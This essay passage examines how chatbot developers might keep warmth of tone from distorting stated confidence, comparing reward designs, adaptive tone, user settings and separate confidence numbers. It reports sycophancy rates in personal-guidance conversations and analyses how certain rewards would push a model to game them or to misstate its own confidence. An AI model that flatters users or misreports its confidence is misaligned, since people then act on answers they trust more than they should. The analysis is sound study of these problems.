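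In practice, the two companies' approaches are closer than "principles" and "character" suggest. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it another name and personality, but doesn't let them make it deceive users in ways that could harm those users. Like OpenAI, it therefore makes tone adjustable and keeps honesty mostly fixed. Under either approach, a developer could train with one reward signal or several. OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods for its values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

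### Separate scores for warmth and confidence

The best reason to train confidence and warmth separately is that they need different evidence. A developer can check stated confidence against an answer key, and the best number for a given answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Warmth has no answer key, and people reasonably differ about how much they want. With separate scores, a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier can see whether its confidence has drifted and correct it without losing the friendliness. An outside auditor can also check for this drift.

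The main objection to separate training is that both scores still adjust the same model weights and often apply to the same words. If raters find "I think it may have been 1973" gentle, the warmth score will reward the hedges. A confidence score that covers wording will count them as doubt and may penalise them. The result then depends on how heavily each score counts. The GPT-4o update illustrates the risk, since its parts had each looked beneficial before OpenAI combined them. Developers who train the signals separately therefore need to test the finished model in both tones, even if each score improved during training.

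### One reward for being warm and right

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that warmth and accuracy interact, and suggest rewarding them jointly. The case for joint rewards is strongest when failures occur in particular combinations, such as a sad user with a false belief. Average scores can miss these failures, because two models could each answer half their questions correctly and write half their replies warmly, yet differ in how often a reply is both correct and warm.

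| | Average accuracy | Average warmth | Average of accuracy + warmth | Average of accuracy × warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: warm when wrong, cold when right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B: warm when right, cold when wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding the scores gives both models the same reward, even though Model A never writes a reply that is both warm and correct. Multiplying them rewards that combination, so a model can't make up for a false answer by being warm.

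But Model B's warmth has become a sign that it is right, which is also a serious fault. Multiplying the scores encourages this because warmth is rewarded only when the answer is correct. If friendly remarks are penalized at all, for example for adding length, the model does best by saving them for answers it is sure of. Rewards based on a simulated reader's conclusions carry the same risk. Multiplying the scores also gives almost no reward to a correct but curt answer to a programming question. A developer could avoid both problems by adding the scores and testing the difficult combinations separately, but would have to think of those combinations in advance.

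### Tone that depends on the task

Someone fixing a spreadsheet formula and someone whose father has just died want different things from a chatbot. If warmth may reduce accuracy, a developer can limit the risk by making the chatbot warm only where warmth helps people. Adaptive tone also did better than uniform warmth on the belief-honesty test in the fine-tuning experiments by Shi and colleagues.

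This proposal is weakest where people most want warmth. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic report on how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A chatbot that adapts its tone to the subject would presumably still be warm in those conversations, so making it brisker on subjects like spreadsheets wouldn't reduce sycophancy where it is worst. The report doesn't show that warmth caused the sycophancy, since few claims on these two subjects can be checked and people often describe only their own side.

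Many conversations also don't fit one category. A parent who writes that they are terrified and need to know the right dose of paracetamol is asking for both comfort and a number. A system that chooses one tone for the whole reply has to treat this as either an emotional conversation or a medical one. It would do better to choose the tone sentence by sentence, stating the dose plainly and being kind in the sentences around it. But that requires separating warmth from confidence within the reply, which adaptive tone was supposed to make unnecessary.

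### Warmth chosen by the user

OpenAI's argument about its 500 million users is a good one, because people differ in how much warmth they like and a company has no special authority to decide for them. Letting users set the warmth also has an advantage that OpenAI doesn't mention. Someone who has turned it up knows why the replies are friendly, so they have less reason to take "What a fun question!" as a sign of anything about the answer.

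However, users who choose a tone haven't necessarily agreed to less accurate answers. They can see the change in tone at once, but could use the chatbot for months without noticing that it was wrong slightly more often. The people who turn warmth up may also be the ones it influences most, though no published experiment seems to have tested this. The setting would be easier to defend if the developer had shown that accuracy and calibration stay the same at every level, or told users how much they change.

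### A number outside the prose

A developer could also keep the prose as warm as the user likes and show the confidence separately, for example as "60%" in a box beside the answer. Users would not mistake the number for politeness. The developer could compute it after the model finished the answer, as Jenane and colleagues do, and correct it without changing the wording. This design is also becoming easier to build. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an interface in October 2026 that can combine text with visuals and interactive elements, according to its release notes.

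The main difficulty is deciding what the number refers to. A reply about the Opera House makes one claim, but a reply about a tenancy dispute may contain twenty, some certain and some doubtful. One number for the whole reply hides these differences, but giving every claim its own number clutters the page. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a percentage meant even for a single reply. The same ChatGPT release lets the model start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later, so a number shown at the start could be out of date by the end.

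Always showing a confidence number may also be unkind. According to Anthropic's constitution, someone facing a difficult diagnosis may want to explore it without being told how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude should gently find out what they want to know. The box would show the chance that an answer is right, not the chance that a treatment works, but the two can coincide when the question is "Will I recover?" An app could hide the number until the user taps on it, which would protect people who don't want to see it. But few of the users surveyed by Warren and colleagues asked chatbots how confident they were, so many who needed the number would probably never tap.

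### When a warm answer has to sound less sure

Stating confidence as a number outside the prose doesn't stop the prose from swaying readers. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a warm tone adds a hypothetical 8 percentage points to the confidence readers take from the stated number, while a neutral tone adds none. Readers of a warm answer marked "70%" would then be 78% confident in it, so the model would have to report "62%" for them to end up at 70%.

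In symbols, let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c* the stated confidence and *h* the number of points that warmth adds. Confidence is independent of tone in the text if

*c* = *p* in both tones

and independent of tone in the reader's mind if

*c* = *p* in a neutral reply and *c* = *p* − *h* in a warm one

A model can meet both conditions only if *h* is zero. Otherwise, the developer must either vary the wording with the tone so that readers believe the right thing, or keep the wording the same and accept that readers of warm replies will believe them more than they should.

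The argument for saying "62%" is that communication should produce accurate beliefs. A doctor who knows that patients may hear "possibly" as tact should choose words with that in mind. Overconfidence is also often the more harmful mistake. Someone who doesn't trust a drug interaction warning enough looks it up, while someone too sure of an all-clear may take the tablets.

But an average of 8 points could mean that half of readers add 16 points to a warm answer and the other half add nothing.

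| Warm reply states | Readers who add 16 points believe | Readers who add nothing believe | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| "62%" | 78% | 62% | 70% |

With "62%", readers' average estimate is exactly right, but every reader is wrong by 8 points. The change still halves the average squared error (from 128 to 64, in squared percentage points) because it reduces the largest mistakes. But it misleads the people who took the chatbot at its word, who had been reading the number correctly.

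Compensation has other drawbacks. Answers stated at 62% would be right 70% of the time, so the warm chatbot would fail an ordinary calibration test. Someone who copied the figure into an email would pass on the lowered number without the friendly tone it was meant to offset, and another program that read it would use it as the actual probability. Compensation could also make readers' bias permanent. A person who adds 8 points to a warm "70%" could in time notice that such answers are right only 70% of the time, and stop adding them. If the stated figure is 62%, adding 8 points gives the right answer, so they have no reason to stop.

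The correction also has to vary with the level of confidence, because adding 8 points to 95% would put the reader's estimate above 100%. If warmth instead adds a constant amount to the log-odds, the shift that turns 62% into 70% means that an answer must be stated as about 93% for readers to take it as 95%. A developer would have to measure the effect at each level of confidence, and probably for different kinds of warmth and different groups of readers.

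Anthropic's honesty rules apply to both options. A model that says "I'm 62% sure" when its estimate is 70% makes a false statement about itself, and a reader who takes the number literally will think the model is less confident than it is. A model that says "70%" in a tone known to make people interpret it as 78% comes close to what Anthropic's constitution calls a false impression created by technically true statements. The constitution defines deception as an attempt to create a false belief, so an honest number with an unwanted side effect is easier to defend than a deliberately wrong one. The honest number would be harder to defend if the developer had measured the side effect and kept the tone because users liked it.

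The objection is weaker for words than for numbers. "70%" has a fixed meaning, but "probably" means roughly what readers take it to mean, which already varies by setting. A slightly weaker phrase in a warm reply can therefore convey the same thing to a different audience, provided that warmth sways most of those readers by similar amounts; otherwise, it will still mislead some of them.

A developer can also try to reduce *h* by changing only the warmth. The friendly Opera House reply ends with "Hope the night goes brilliantly!", a cheerful line that makes it easier for the quiz writer to stop thinking about the 60%. It could instead end with "Do look it up before you print the answer sheets, I'd hate for it to spoil your night!", which is just as kind and draws attention to the doubt. This ending would suit only answers that need checking, so the model would still have to identify them.
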